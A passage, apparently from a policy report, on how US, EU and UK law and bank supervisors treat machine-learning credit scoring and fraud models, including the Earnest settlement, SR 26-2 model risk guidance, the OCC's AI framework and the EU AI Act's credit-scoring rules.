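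The courts will have to interpret the Act for themselves, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. That weakens both the 1977 position and the new one. In the meantime, the Act protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under that law in its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* ruling, but it has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and business loans. Like the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission has pulled back from enforcement. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that it stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August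 2026.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Fourteen attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This legal dispute is the same as the one over Model 1 and Model 2, and a lender that operates nationally may have to satisfy both sides.

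### Massachusetts and Earnest

States can take action against lenders over their underwriting models. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in one such case (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them, so no court has ruled on them.

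Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Two graduates with the same income, debts and payment record could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. The central allegation in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* was that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points because of their college's rate, which affected both approvals and loan terms.

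This model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights Earnest's staff had chosen by hand, though the attorney general described the case as one about artificial intelligence. The model's simplicity made the offending input easy to find but did not prevent the alleged harm. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly to replicate decisions from the refinancing business. If so, a bias in the old decisions could have passed into the new model even after Earnest removed the input that caused it.

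Other allegations concerned the people and rules around the models:

- Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's recommendations without a written policy on exceptions.
- Until June 2023, an automatic rule refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before any assessment of whether they could repay.
- Staff chose reasons for refusal from a menu that at times lacked the real reason, such as the applicant's college, and picked another one instead.
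- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate, school rankings and the immigration rule. It must test its models and automatic rules for discrimination every year and after events such as a model update. It must also keep an inventory of each model's data, settings and test results, and record the inputs and prediction for every application. The agreement requires methods to ensure that Earnest uses "interpretable models" for underwriting. It doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether boosted trees with a tested explanation tool would qualify.

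Massachusetts would have a harder time bringing part of this case today. The attorney general alleged that each use of the Cohort Default Rate violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and therefore state consumer law. A lender could now cite the amended Regulation B in response. But the attorney general also alleged that using the rate was an unfair practice in its own right, and that claim doesn't depend on the CFPB's reading of the Act. *Algorithmic UDAP* points out that the federal unfairness test has no separate step about alternatives, but does weigh a practice's injury to consumers against its benefits. Under a state law with a similar test, an attorney general could use a model like Model 2 as evidence that the lender could have kept nearly all the benefit while causing less injury.

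## What do US bank supervisors require of a complex model?

US bank supervisors allow neural networks and don't require banks to choose models that people can interpret. Since April 2026, their guidance has advised large banks to test each model as thoroughly as its complexity and importance warrant, but supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from this advice. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI without defining either, so it is unclear whether the guidance covers the newest networks trained on raw transactions.

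The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the guidance together. It covers whether a model works and whether the bank controls it. Separate laws require lenders to give reasons for refusals and forbid them to discriminate.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the first version of the model risk management guidance in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Orrick, reports that banks spent heavily on complying with it. The industry complained that examiners applied it more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had to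 clarify that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC issued it as letter FIL-15-2026, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The table shows the main changes that Orrick identifies.

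| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with assets of $1 billion or more | Banks with assets above $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and no longer those that apply purely mathematical theories |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | Enough independence to stay objective |
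| Board and senior managers | Detailed duties | General principles on clear roles and accountability |

The agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion figure if its models are unusually numerous or complex. A $5 billion bank that uses a neural network to decide most of its loans would be an obvious candidate.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank never tests its credit model, an examiner can't object merely because the guidance recommends testing. But if the model predicts half the true number of defaults and leaves the bank short of provisions, the examiner can treat the lack of testing as an unsafe practice. An untested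 model that has worked well so far is a harder case, which the guidance leaves to the examiner's judgement.

### Which models count, and how much testing they need

The agencies define a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. Boosted trees and neural networks that estimate a probability of default (PD) clearly qualify. The agencies don't say how complex a method has to be, but a scorecard for a large portfolio probably qualifies too.

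This definition gives banks a small reason to keep using rules instead of learned models to detect money laundering. A rule that flags every cash deposit above a certain amount falls outside the guidance, so a bank that replaces its rules with a learned model takes on more validation work. Yet in the simulation for Project Aurora, learned models found more than twice as many launderers as rules did. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money laundering (AML) models, which had addressed duplicate testing and rapid updates, and did not replace it.

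How much testing a model needs depends on its *inherent risk* and its *materiality*. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and weaknesses in its data. Materiality combines exposure (how much business depends on the model) with purpose (what the bank uses it for). The agencies regard models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks as riskier than others.

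The same network can therefore need very different treatment depending on its use. If a bank uses it to decide on $4 billion of personal loans a year, its inherent risk and materiality are both high, and it needs rigorous testing. If the bank uses the same complex network only to choose which customers receive an advertisement, it may class the network as immaterial. The bank can then just record that the model exists, monitor its performance and check whether its use has become more important. If the bank later used the advertising scores to set credit limits, it would be extending the model beyond its original purpose, which the agencies say calls for further analysis.

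In *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026), the accounting firm PwC expects the models that drive banks' main capital figures to remain under rigorous oversight, while banks apply lighter oversight to less important ones.

The agencies also advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. This matters for a transaction foundation model, which a bank may adapt to credit scoring, fraud detection and marketing. A fault in the shared network could affect all three at once, even if each passed its own tests.

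The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Under this definition, the harm to a creditworthy applicant whom the model wrongly refuses counts only if it costs the bank money, for example through lost business or a lawsuit, so a bank could follow the guidance well and still treat some applicants badly.

### One neural credit model in validation

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets wants to use a neural network to make decisions on personal loans. The network has 120 named inputs, and its developers trained it on loans made from 2021 to 2024. The bank tests it in the second half of 2026. The figures are invented, and the agencies do not prescribe any of these tests or thresholds.

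The developers first write down the model's purpose, which here is to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within 12 months. The validator then examines the model's *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether its design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. With a scorecard, the validator can check whether each characteristic earns a sensible number of points. A network is harder to check this way because it has thousands of weights, and no theory of credit predicts what any of them should be.

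The agencies accept this difficulty and note that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than an evaluation of theory. For neural networks, this is probably the most important sentence in the guidance, because it gives a bank a way to validate a model whose structure nobody can justify weight by weight.

The validator uses both methods. For the benchmark, she trains a scorecard and boosted trees on the same loans. The network's AUC is 0.762, compared with 0.758 for the trees and 0.721 for the scorecard. The network clearly beats the scorecard, but she asks whether a lead of 0.004 over the trees justifies the extra difficulty of explaining and maintaining the network. The guidance doesn't require the bank to choose the simpler model.

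She then creates 10,000 pairs of hypothetical applicants, identical except that one has an extra missed payment. In 300 pairs, the extra missed payment lowers the PD. The developers retrain the network with a constraint that prevents this, and its AUC falls to 0.760. She also tests the tool that explains individual refusals, because the guidance doesn't guarantee that an interpretability measure is accurate.

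The next step is *outcomes analysis*, which compares predictions with what borrowers did. The validator uses 20,000 loans from the first half of 2025, which were not in the training data and have now had 12 months to default. The last column shows how much the number of defaults would typically vary by chance alone.

| Applicants | Loans | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed | Typical chance variation |
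|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 12,000 | 360 | 372 | 19 |
| From comparison websites | 8,000 | 440 | 628 | 20 |
| Total | 20,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 28 |

The total is far outside the range chance would produce, so the bank can't use these probabilities as they are. Applicants from comparison websites account for almost all the error, so applying the same correction to everyone would overcharge existing customers.

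The validator recommends using the network for existing customers and keeping the old scorecard for applicants from comparison websites until the developers have retrained the network. Under the guidance, validation serves partly to clarify how a model should be used, so approval with limits is normal. Her test still lacks outcomes for the people the bank refused, and she records this as a limitation.

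The agencies use the term *effective challenge* for critical review by objective experts. The experts need the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to remain objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. If the head of consumer lending wants to launch the network for everyone before Christmas and can overrule the validator without answering her findings, the bank lacks effective challenge even though it has technical tests.

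The old guidance tried to protect validators through separate reporting lines and pay arrangements. The agencies now consider that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the organisation chart. They still warn about conflicts of interest between the groups that build and validate models. The change lets a small bank use one capable team, but it removes a safeguard that an examiner could easily verify.

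After launch, the bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change (*ongoing monitoring*). If performance worsens, the bank can adjust the model's output by hand (an overlay), recalibrate the model or rebuild it. The bank sets its own limits for acceptable performance and decides how often to revalidate the model.

That flexibility is useful in fraud detection, where a bank may retrain a network every week. Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. During a new wave of fraud, a bank could deploy an updated model before finishing the full review if it told the model's users about the model's limitations and monitored the model more closely. The bank could also let the model send payments to staff for review but not decline them.

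### Models from a vendor

Many banks buy their models and never see the code or training data. The agencies acknowledge this but say the same principles apply to these models. They advise a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, to have its own staff or outside experts validate it, and to keep comparing the model's results with actual outcomes.

TabPFN-3, the pretrained network that led the 2026 credit benchmark, was trained on artificial tables, for example, so a validator can't check in the usual way whether its training data resemble the bank's borrowers. She can test its ranking and probabilities on the bank's own loans, which should reveal its tendency to predict too few defaults. The agencies also advise banks to document, justify and evaluate any customisation, which arguably includes the choice of past loans given to the network as examples.

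A bank that lends through an online platform such as Upstart is in a similar position, since the platform's model affects which loans the bank makes. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, notes in a submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that federal bank agencies can examine service providers directly under the Bank Service Company Act. The credit union regulator has no equivalent power, even though credit unions increasingly depend on the same outside systems.

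### Is a transaction model generative?

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They apply its principles to traditional statistical models and other AI. The agencies do not define "generative" or "agentic", but generative AI ordinarily means systems that produce new content, such as text or images, and agentic AI means systems that take actions with some independence.

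A neural network that estimates default from a table of facts is clearly covered. A chatbot's language model that recommends loan decisions is excluded under any ordinary meaning of "generative". Transaction foundation models are harder to classify. Mastercard describes its model as generative but intends to use it for tasks such as recognising fraud. Nubank's nuFormer learned as chatbots' models do, by predicting the next item in a sequence, in this case a customer's history, but it outputs a probability of late payment. Revolut's PRAGMA learned by filling in hidden parts of a history.

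| System | Likely position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees or a network using a table of facts | Covered | Text of the guidance |
| Language model that recommends loan decisions | Excluded | Text, with the ordinary meaning of "generative" |
| Agent that freezes accounts by itself | Excluded | Text, with the ordinary meaning of "agentic" |
| PRAGMA adapted to estimate default | Probably covered | Inference from its output |
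| nuFormer | Probably covered, but less clearly | Inference from its output, despite how it learned |
| Boosted trees using features from a pretrained network | Trees covered, network uncertain | Text for the trees, inference for the network |

The main argument for applying the guidance to these models is that they produce quantitative estimates, such as a probability of default (PD), and the definition of a model refers to such estimates. If coverage depended on the training method, a bank could exempt a credit model by pretraining it differently, even if it still used the model to refuse the same people based on the same data. The agencies also count input quality as part of a model's inherent risk, so a validator who examines boosted trees would have to examine the features they receive from a network, whether or not the guidance covers the network itself.

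There is also a reasonable case that the revised guidance does not cover a model like PRAGMA. The agencies excluded generative AI because it is new and changing fast, and that description also fits a billion-weight transaction network. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that the guidance applies to "traditional models and basic AI applications". Few people would call PRAGMA basic, but Bowman was giving her own views, and the guidance itself covers non-generative AI without requiring it to be basic.

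On balance, a network that produces only a risk estimate fits the text better as a covered model, whatever its owner calls it. A bank would gain little by treating it as excluded, because the agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for any excluded system, and the law on refusals and discrimination applies either way. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to work out many of the problems of AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves.

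### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The name follows an executive order from that autumn. It covers the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and doesn't refer to machines cleverer than people. The OCC prepared the document with the help of such technology, and a person reviewed and approved it.

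The framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, among other uses. According to a footnote, it applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest. A transaction model that fell outside the April guidance could therefore still come up in an OCC examination.

The framework has 16 components, such as data governance, testing and cybersecurity, grouped under six pillars. The last column shows how each pillar applies to a hypothetical agent that investigates suspicious payments and can freeze accounts.

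| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | The agent may freeze an account for a day but not close it |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | An honest customer can't pay the rent |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | An employee must approve any freeze on a wage account |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager receives a weekly count of wrongful freezes |
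| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can switch the agent off and review payments themselves |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Regular tests and a record of every freeze |

Examiners distinguish two kinds of human control, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human *in* the loop approves an action before the system carries it out, while a human *on* the loop watches the system and can step in. A loan officer can approve a refusal in advance, but nobody can approve a card payment within milliseconds, so fraud models usually allow only a human on the loop.

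The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may base the tier on the possible consequences, how much authority it has given the system and how much human oversight there is, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

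This differs from the April guidance, in which complexity increases a model's inherent risk and fixed rules don't count as models. The OCC's approach is better suited to protecting customers, because a wrongly frozen account does the same harm whether a neural network or a one-line rule caused it. But consequences alone don't show how hard a system is to test, so an examiner still needs to know what kind of model the bank uses.

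The OCC's framework creates no binding standard, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't need to define a separate risk appetite for it. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC has told examiners to tailor their work to how material each use is and, for community banks, to the bank's size and complexity.

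In practice, a question may differ little from a requirement. Morrison Foerster observes that the document gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. If an examiner may ask how a bank would shut down an agent, the bank has good reason to prepare an answer. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but banks came to treat parts of it as rules.

### State examiners and the questions banks now face

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported on 16 September 2026 that the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), had published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though most of these banks are small. The CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 state-supervised banks with combined assets of more than $8.38 trillion, about a third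 of the industry's total.

That averages about $2.4 billion per bank, far below the $30 billion at which the federal guidance becomes most relevant. The state guide could therefore have the most effect on banks that the federal agencies have largely left to their own judgement. Those banks are also the most likely to buy a model they couldn't have built, and they may have few staff who can test it.

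In April, the federal agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence from the public, often before issuing new guidance. In mid-August, Better Markets still described the request as a promise.

*FDIC approved a bank built for AI agents*, an industry newsletter from Multimodal, reports that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners haven't waited for new guidance and now ask about AI governance, vendor risk and emergency shutdown in every routine examination. A single newsletter is weak evidence for a claim about every examination, but all three subjects also appear in the OCC's framework. Bowman has said that supervisors also need to know, for each use, whether the task is material, how many employees can access the system, and whether it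 directly affects customers, as credit decisions do.

### The argument over a lighter touch

Bowman defends the narrower guidance by arguing that supervisors had gradually stretched SR 11-7 beyond its original purpose. Guidance written in 2011 for conventional models may not suit systems that change every few months. A bank that had to complete a full validation before trying a tool that summarises documents might never try it. Small banks would suffer most because they have fewer people to do the work.

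In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) told a Financial Stability Board event that supervisors should apply less scrutiny to lower-risk uses of AI and that controls suited to a large bank may not suit a small one. She also argues that strict supervision can hurt the people it should protect. In *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, Bowman (2026) said that AI could help lenders find sound borrowers with little credit history, but acknowledged that using it for credit decisions raises more substantial legal challenges than other uses.

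Better Markets objects that the agencies have relaxed oversight in the wrong place, because the April guidance covers familiar statistical models but leaves out generative and agentic AI, the systems that people understand least. The agencies gave reasons such as novelty and rapid change for the exclusion, but the group points out that SR 11-7 treated those same qualities as increasing model risk. It wants the agencies to include these systems in the guidance and adapt the expectations to the technology.

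This argument is strong when a bank lets a language model or an agent make decisions about customers. It is weaker for most current uses, because banks can't validate a general-purpose chatbot the way they validate a PD model when there may be no single outcome to compare with its predictions. The agencies could address both Bowman's point about fit and Better Markets' demand for coverage by writing separate expectations for these systems, and the planned request for information could lead to that.

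Better Markets argues that lenders should not use an underwriting system that can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing an applicant. It wants lenders to show that a system can do this before they deploy it, so that applicants don't have to prove a failure afterwards. It cites Consumer Financial Protection Bureau findings, published in early 2025, that lenders' scoring models had produced refusals the lenders couldn't explain as the law requires.

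Ending the exclusion of generative AI would do little about those refusals. Credit scoring models are mostly not generative, so the April guidance already covers them, and the law already requires banks to give reasons. But the guidance doesn't require banks to test whether those reasons are accurate, and examiners are likely to check refusal letters only if their agency makes this a priority. Inaccurate letters will rarely cause a bank to fail, and Bowman has said that the Federal Reserve is concentrating on material financial risk and on problems that could cause a failure.

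The two sides also differ over who should be accountable for a model. The 2026 guidance replaced the detailed duties of boards and senior managers with general principles, which gives each bank more freedom to decide. Under the OCC's framework, boards and senior managers *may* name accountable executives. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, Better Markets asks for a named senior person to be accountable for each material or high-risk use. The bank could not pass that responsibility to a vendor, and the person would remain accountable even if nobody could explain a particular decision.

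A named owner would have a personal reason to limit a network's use until the tests were convincing, although naming one wouldn't make the network easier to understand. This would take little extra work at a bank that already records who built, validated and approved each model. A bank with thousands of small AI tools would find it harder to assign an owner to every one, so the proposal covers only material and high-risk uses.

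## What do supervisors in Europe, the United Kingdom and Asia require?

From 2 December 2027, EU law will treat software that scores people for credit as high-risk, so lenders and their suppliers will have to test, document and supervise it more closely. Fraud detection is exempt. The strictest rules apply to the models banks use to calculate their capital, which need a supervisor's permission. The United Kingdom and Singapore rely on broad guidance for financial firms. None of these regimes bans neural networks, but all expect a bank to show more than good predictions.

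### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to its use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. According to the Act's preamble, such scores affect access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Point 5(b) applies only to "natural persons", so it doesn't cover loans to companies but probably covers loans to sole traders.

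A system listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk label if it does only a minor task, such as sorting files for a person to assess. Credit models can't use this exception, because it excludes any system that profiles people.

The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

| Duty | Who has it | What it could mean for a neural credit model |
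|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Look for foreseeable harm, such as refusing sound borrowers with thin files |
| Data governance | Provider | Check whether past loans represent future applicants, and look for bias |
| Documentation and logs | Provider, with the deployer keeping logs | Describe the design and keep automatic records of the system's use |
| Accuracy and robustness | Provider | Measure accuracy, state it in the instructions and test for faults |
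| Human oversight | Both | Give trained staff the means to override a score |
| Assessment of effects on rights | Deployer | Before first use, work out who could suffer harm and how they could complain |
| Explanation | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a refusal and the main elements of the decision |

The EU AI Act sets no minimum AUC, and no outside body has to approve a credit model before a lender uses it. The provider assesses its own compliance and enters the system in an EU database. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine, which for a large company is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

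A bank that adapts a general-purpose language model for credit scoring could take on the provider's duties too. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, draft European Commission guidance would apply the high-risk duties to suppliers of such systems unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in their contracts, marketing and technical documents. If a bank scored applicants with a system whose supplier had excluded that use, the bank would become the provider.

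Banks already do much of this work under other rules. The Act lets them meet most of its quality-management duties by following banking law on internal governance, and it normally makes their financial supervisor responsible for enforcement. The European Banking Authority compared the two sets of rules in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* warns that the two may still not fit together seamlessly, and that a bank that satisfies its banking supervisor doesn't automatically comply with the Act.

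The law firm's caution is reasonable, because the two regimes concern different harms. If a model wrongly refuses 300 creditworthy applicants from one region, the bank loses some interest income, which a validator might consider immaterial. An assessment of people's rights would have to cover the harm to those applicants.

Hogan Lovells also reports that institutions have to make conservative assumptions because it is unclear which statistical methods count as AI. A bank that keeps a logistic regression to avoid the Act could therefore give up accuracy and still have to comply with it.

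### A later start date

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the new start date would depend on when technical standards became available, but would be no later than 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses in Annex III.

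The new Article 113 instead sets a fixed date, 2 December 2027, for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). They entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), published that day.

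Lenders gained 16 months. They may have longer for models already in use, because the Act covers a system introduced before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a scorecard with a neural network would surely count as a significant change, but retraining the same network on newer loans might not. Lenders therefore have a reason to launch a model in November 2027 and avoid redesigning it afterwards.

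Another amendment may help lenders test for bias, which requires data that EU law protects especially strictly, such as ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### Should fraud detection be exempt?

Point 5(b) excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. The preamble repeats the exclusion without giving a reason, but there are at least three arguments for it.

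Issuers approve or decline card payments too quickly for anyone to review them first. They could still meet the Act's requirement for human oversight by monitoring the rate of false alarms and keeping the power to switch the model off, because the Act does not require a person to approve every decision.

Secrecy is a better argument for an exemption, because if a bank tells a thief that two small test payments gave him away, he will skip them next time. Secrecy justifies limiting what a bank must explain to a suspect, but not exempting the bank from checking its data or measuring its accuracy, because a customer would not see either one.

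The third argument for lighter rules is that delaying updates to fraud models exposes more people to fraud. These models need frequent updates, and if paperwork held one up for a month, thieves would have an extra month to use a new trick. This is probably the strongest reason for lighter rules, though a regulator could allow urgent updates and review them afterwards, as US bank supervisors do.

The objection is that a false fraud alert can hurt someone as much as a refused loan. If Ana's bank wrongly refuses her a loan, she can apply elsewhere, and after December 2027 she can ask the bank to explain the model's part in the decision. But the AI Act gives her no right to an explanation if the bank's fraud model wrongly freezes her current account.

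A customer whose card is blocked still has some protection. Under EU payments law, the bank must normally tell her and give its reasons, unless this would compromise security or break another law. Data protection law on automated decisions can also apply. These rules help her after the card is blocked, whereas the high-risk duties would make the bank look for faults in the system before launching it.

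Deleting the exemption would not put models that detect stolen cards on the high-risk list, because point 5(b) concerns creditworthiness, which they don't measure. Most models that detect money laundering would also stay off the list. To cover frozen accounts, the EU would have to add a new use to Annex III. The Commission can add uses in the area of essential services if they pose at least as great a risk as those already listed.

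The exemption matters most where fraud and credit overlap. Zhou and colleagues used a model to detect people who borrow without intending to repay. A lender could call this fraud detection, since such borrowers are dishonest, or credit scoring, since the model predicts who won't repay. If the lender uses the output to set interest rates and credit limits for ordinary applicants, credit scoring is the better description. A transaction foundation model that a bank has adapted to both tasks would be high-risk when used for credit scoring and exempt when used for fraud detection.

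### Models that set a bank's capital

The preamble also says that models used to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. These models have had their own, stricter regime for about two decades. A bank can use regulators' standard risk weights, or it can ask for permission to base its requirement on its own estimates of probability of default (PD) and, for some loans, loss given default (LGD).

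The PD matters because it feeds into this formula:

capital = exposure × LGD × (PD in a very bad year − PD)

The bank subtracts the ordinary PD because provisions should already cover expected losses. For mortgages, the international Basel rules define the bad-year PD as

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √0.15 × 3.09) / √0.85]

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The 0.15 measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together, and the 3.09 represents a year so bad that it is expected once in a thousand years. The table applies the formula to €1 billion of mortgages with an LGD of 20%.

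| PD stated by the model | PD in the bad year | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.6% | €31.3 million |
| 1% | 11.0% | €20.1 million |

Halving the estimated probability of default (PD) cuts the capital requirement by 36%. A bank therefore benefits from a model that underestimates PD, at least until losses occur, so supervisors have good reason to ask where the estimate came from.

The ECB (2025) published a revised guide to these internal models on 28 July 2025. It added a section on machine learning because banks had asked for clarity, according to the ECB's FAQ. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025) describes the aim as ensuring that such models are adequately explainable and that "their performance justifies their complexity". Management Solutions' *Guide to internal models* (2025) also lists robust governance. A later update kept the criteria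 on explainability, complexity and data standards, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

In the 2026 benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, most of the improvement over logistic regression came from switching to boosted trees. A bank with similar results could make a reasonable case for that switch under the complexity test. Going further, to a pretrained network such as TabPFN-3, would be harder to justify, particularly as TabPFN-3 tended to understate the probability of default.

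Retraining is also harder than in fraud detection. EU capital law requires a bank to get permission for any material change to an approved model and to notify its supervisor of other changes. A network that updated its own weights every night would be a different model each day, so a bank would have to fix the weights, retrain at planned intervals and compare the versions before switching. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) compared supervisors' guidance on model risk for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. Among other gaps, they found that rules on model changes often leave it unclear what counts as a change when a model learns continuously.

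### Why capital models have changed slowly

Some banks have overcome these obstacles. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank that has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk. One example doesn't show how common this is, or whether any bank uses a deep network to do it. The EBA's finding that 92% of EU banks deploy AI doesn't show this either, because it counts every kind of use.

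EU law contains several obstacles besides the approval process:

- A PD estimate must be "plausible and intuitive". As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, Dutch supervisors have pointed out that AI can produce results that aren't intuitive but turn out to be more accurate than a traditional model's.
- A bank normally needs at least five years of default history. Revolut trained PRAGMA on 25 months of events. A bank could rank borrowers with recent transactions and use older defaults to set the level of the PDs, but it would have to show that the older defaults were still relevant.
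- The bank must use its ratings in real decisions, including loan approvals. A PD model for consumers that escapes the AI Act as a capital model is therefore likely to become high-risk through its use in lending.

Because of the third obstacle, a bank can't avoid the rules on credit decisions by using a complex network only to calculate capital, where no applicant needs a letter explaining the outcome.

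Supervisors' distrust of opaque capital models is also older than deep learning. In 2001, while preparing to let banks use their own ratings, the Basel Committee warned that a "black box" that staff didn't understand gave no confidence in the estimates. After the financial crisis, the Committee's Basel III reforms removed some modelling options and set floors under banks' estimates and the resulting capital.

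### The UK's principles

The UK's main text on banks' models is SS1/23, a supervisory statement that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued in May 2023. It applies to banks with permission to use internal models for capital, but once it applies, it covers all their models, including those for fraud and lending. It has five principles:

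1. Identify every model and classify it by risk.
2. Give the board and senior managers clear responsibility.
3. Develop, test and use models soundly.
4. Have independent people validate them.
5. Limit the damage a poor model can do, for example by adjusting its output or restricting its use.

SS1/23 is broader than the 2026 US guidance because it counts methods with qualitative output as models and does not exclude generative AI. A language model that drafts credit assessments could therefore fall within it. Banks are also expected under SS1/23 to make a named senior manager accountable for the whole framework. The campaign group Better Markets has been asking US agencies to adopt the same expectation for high-risk AI.

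Explainability affects a model's risk classification. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the PRA takes explainability to mean how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and counts a lack of it as part of the model's complexity. An opaque model therefore gets a higher risk rating and more validation, but is not automatically banned.

Many firms would struggle with that validation. In the 2024 UK survey, about half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. A named manager at such a firm is still accountable for the model.

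### Is a human in the loop enough?

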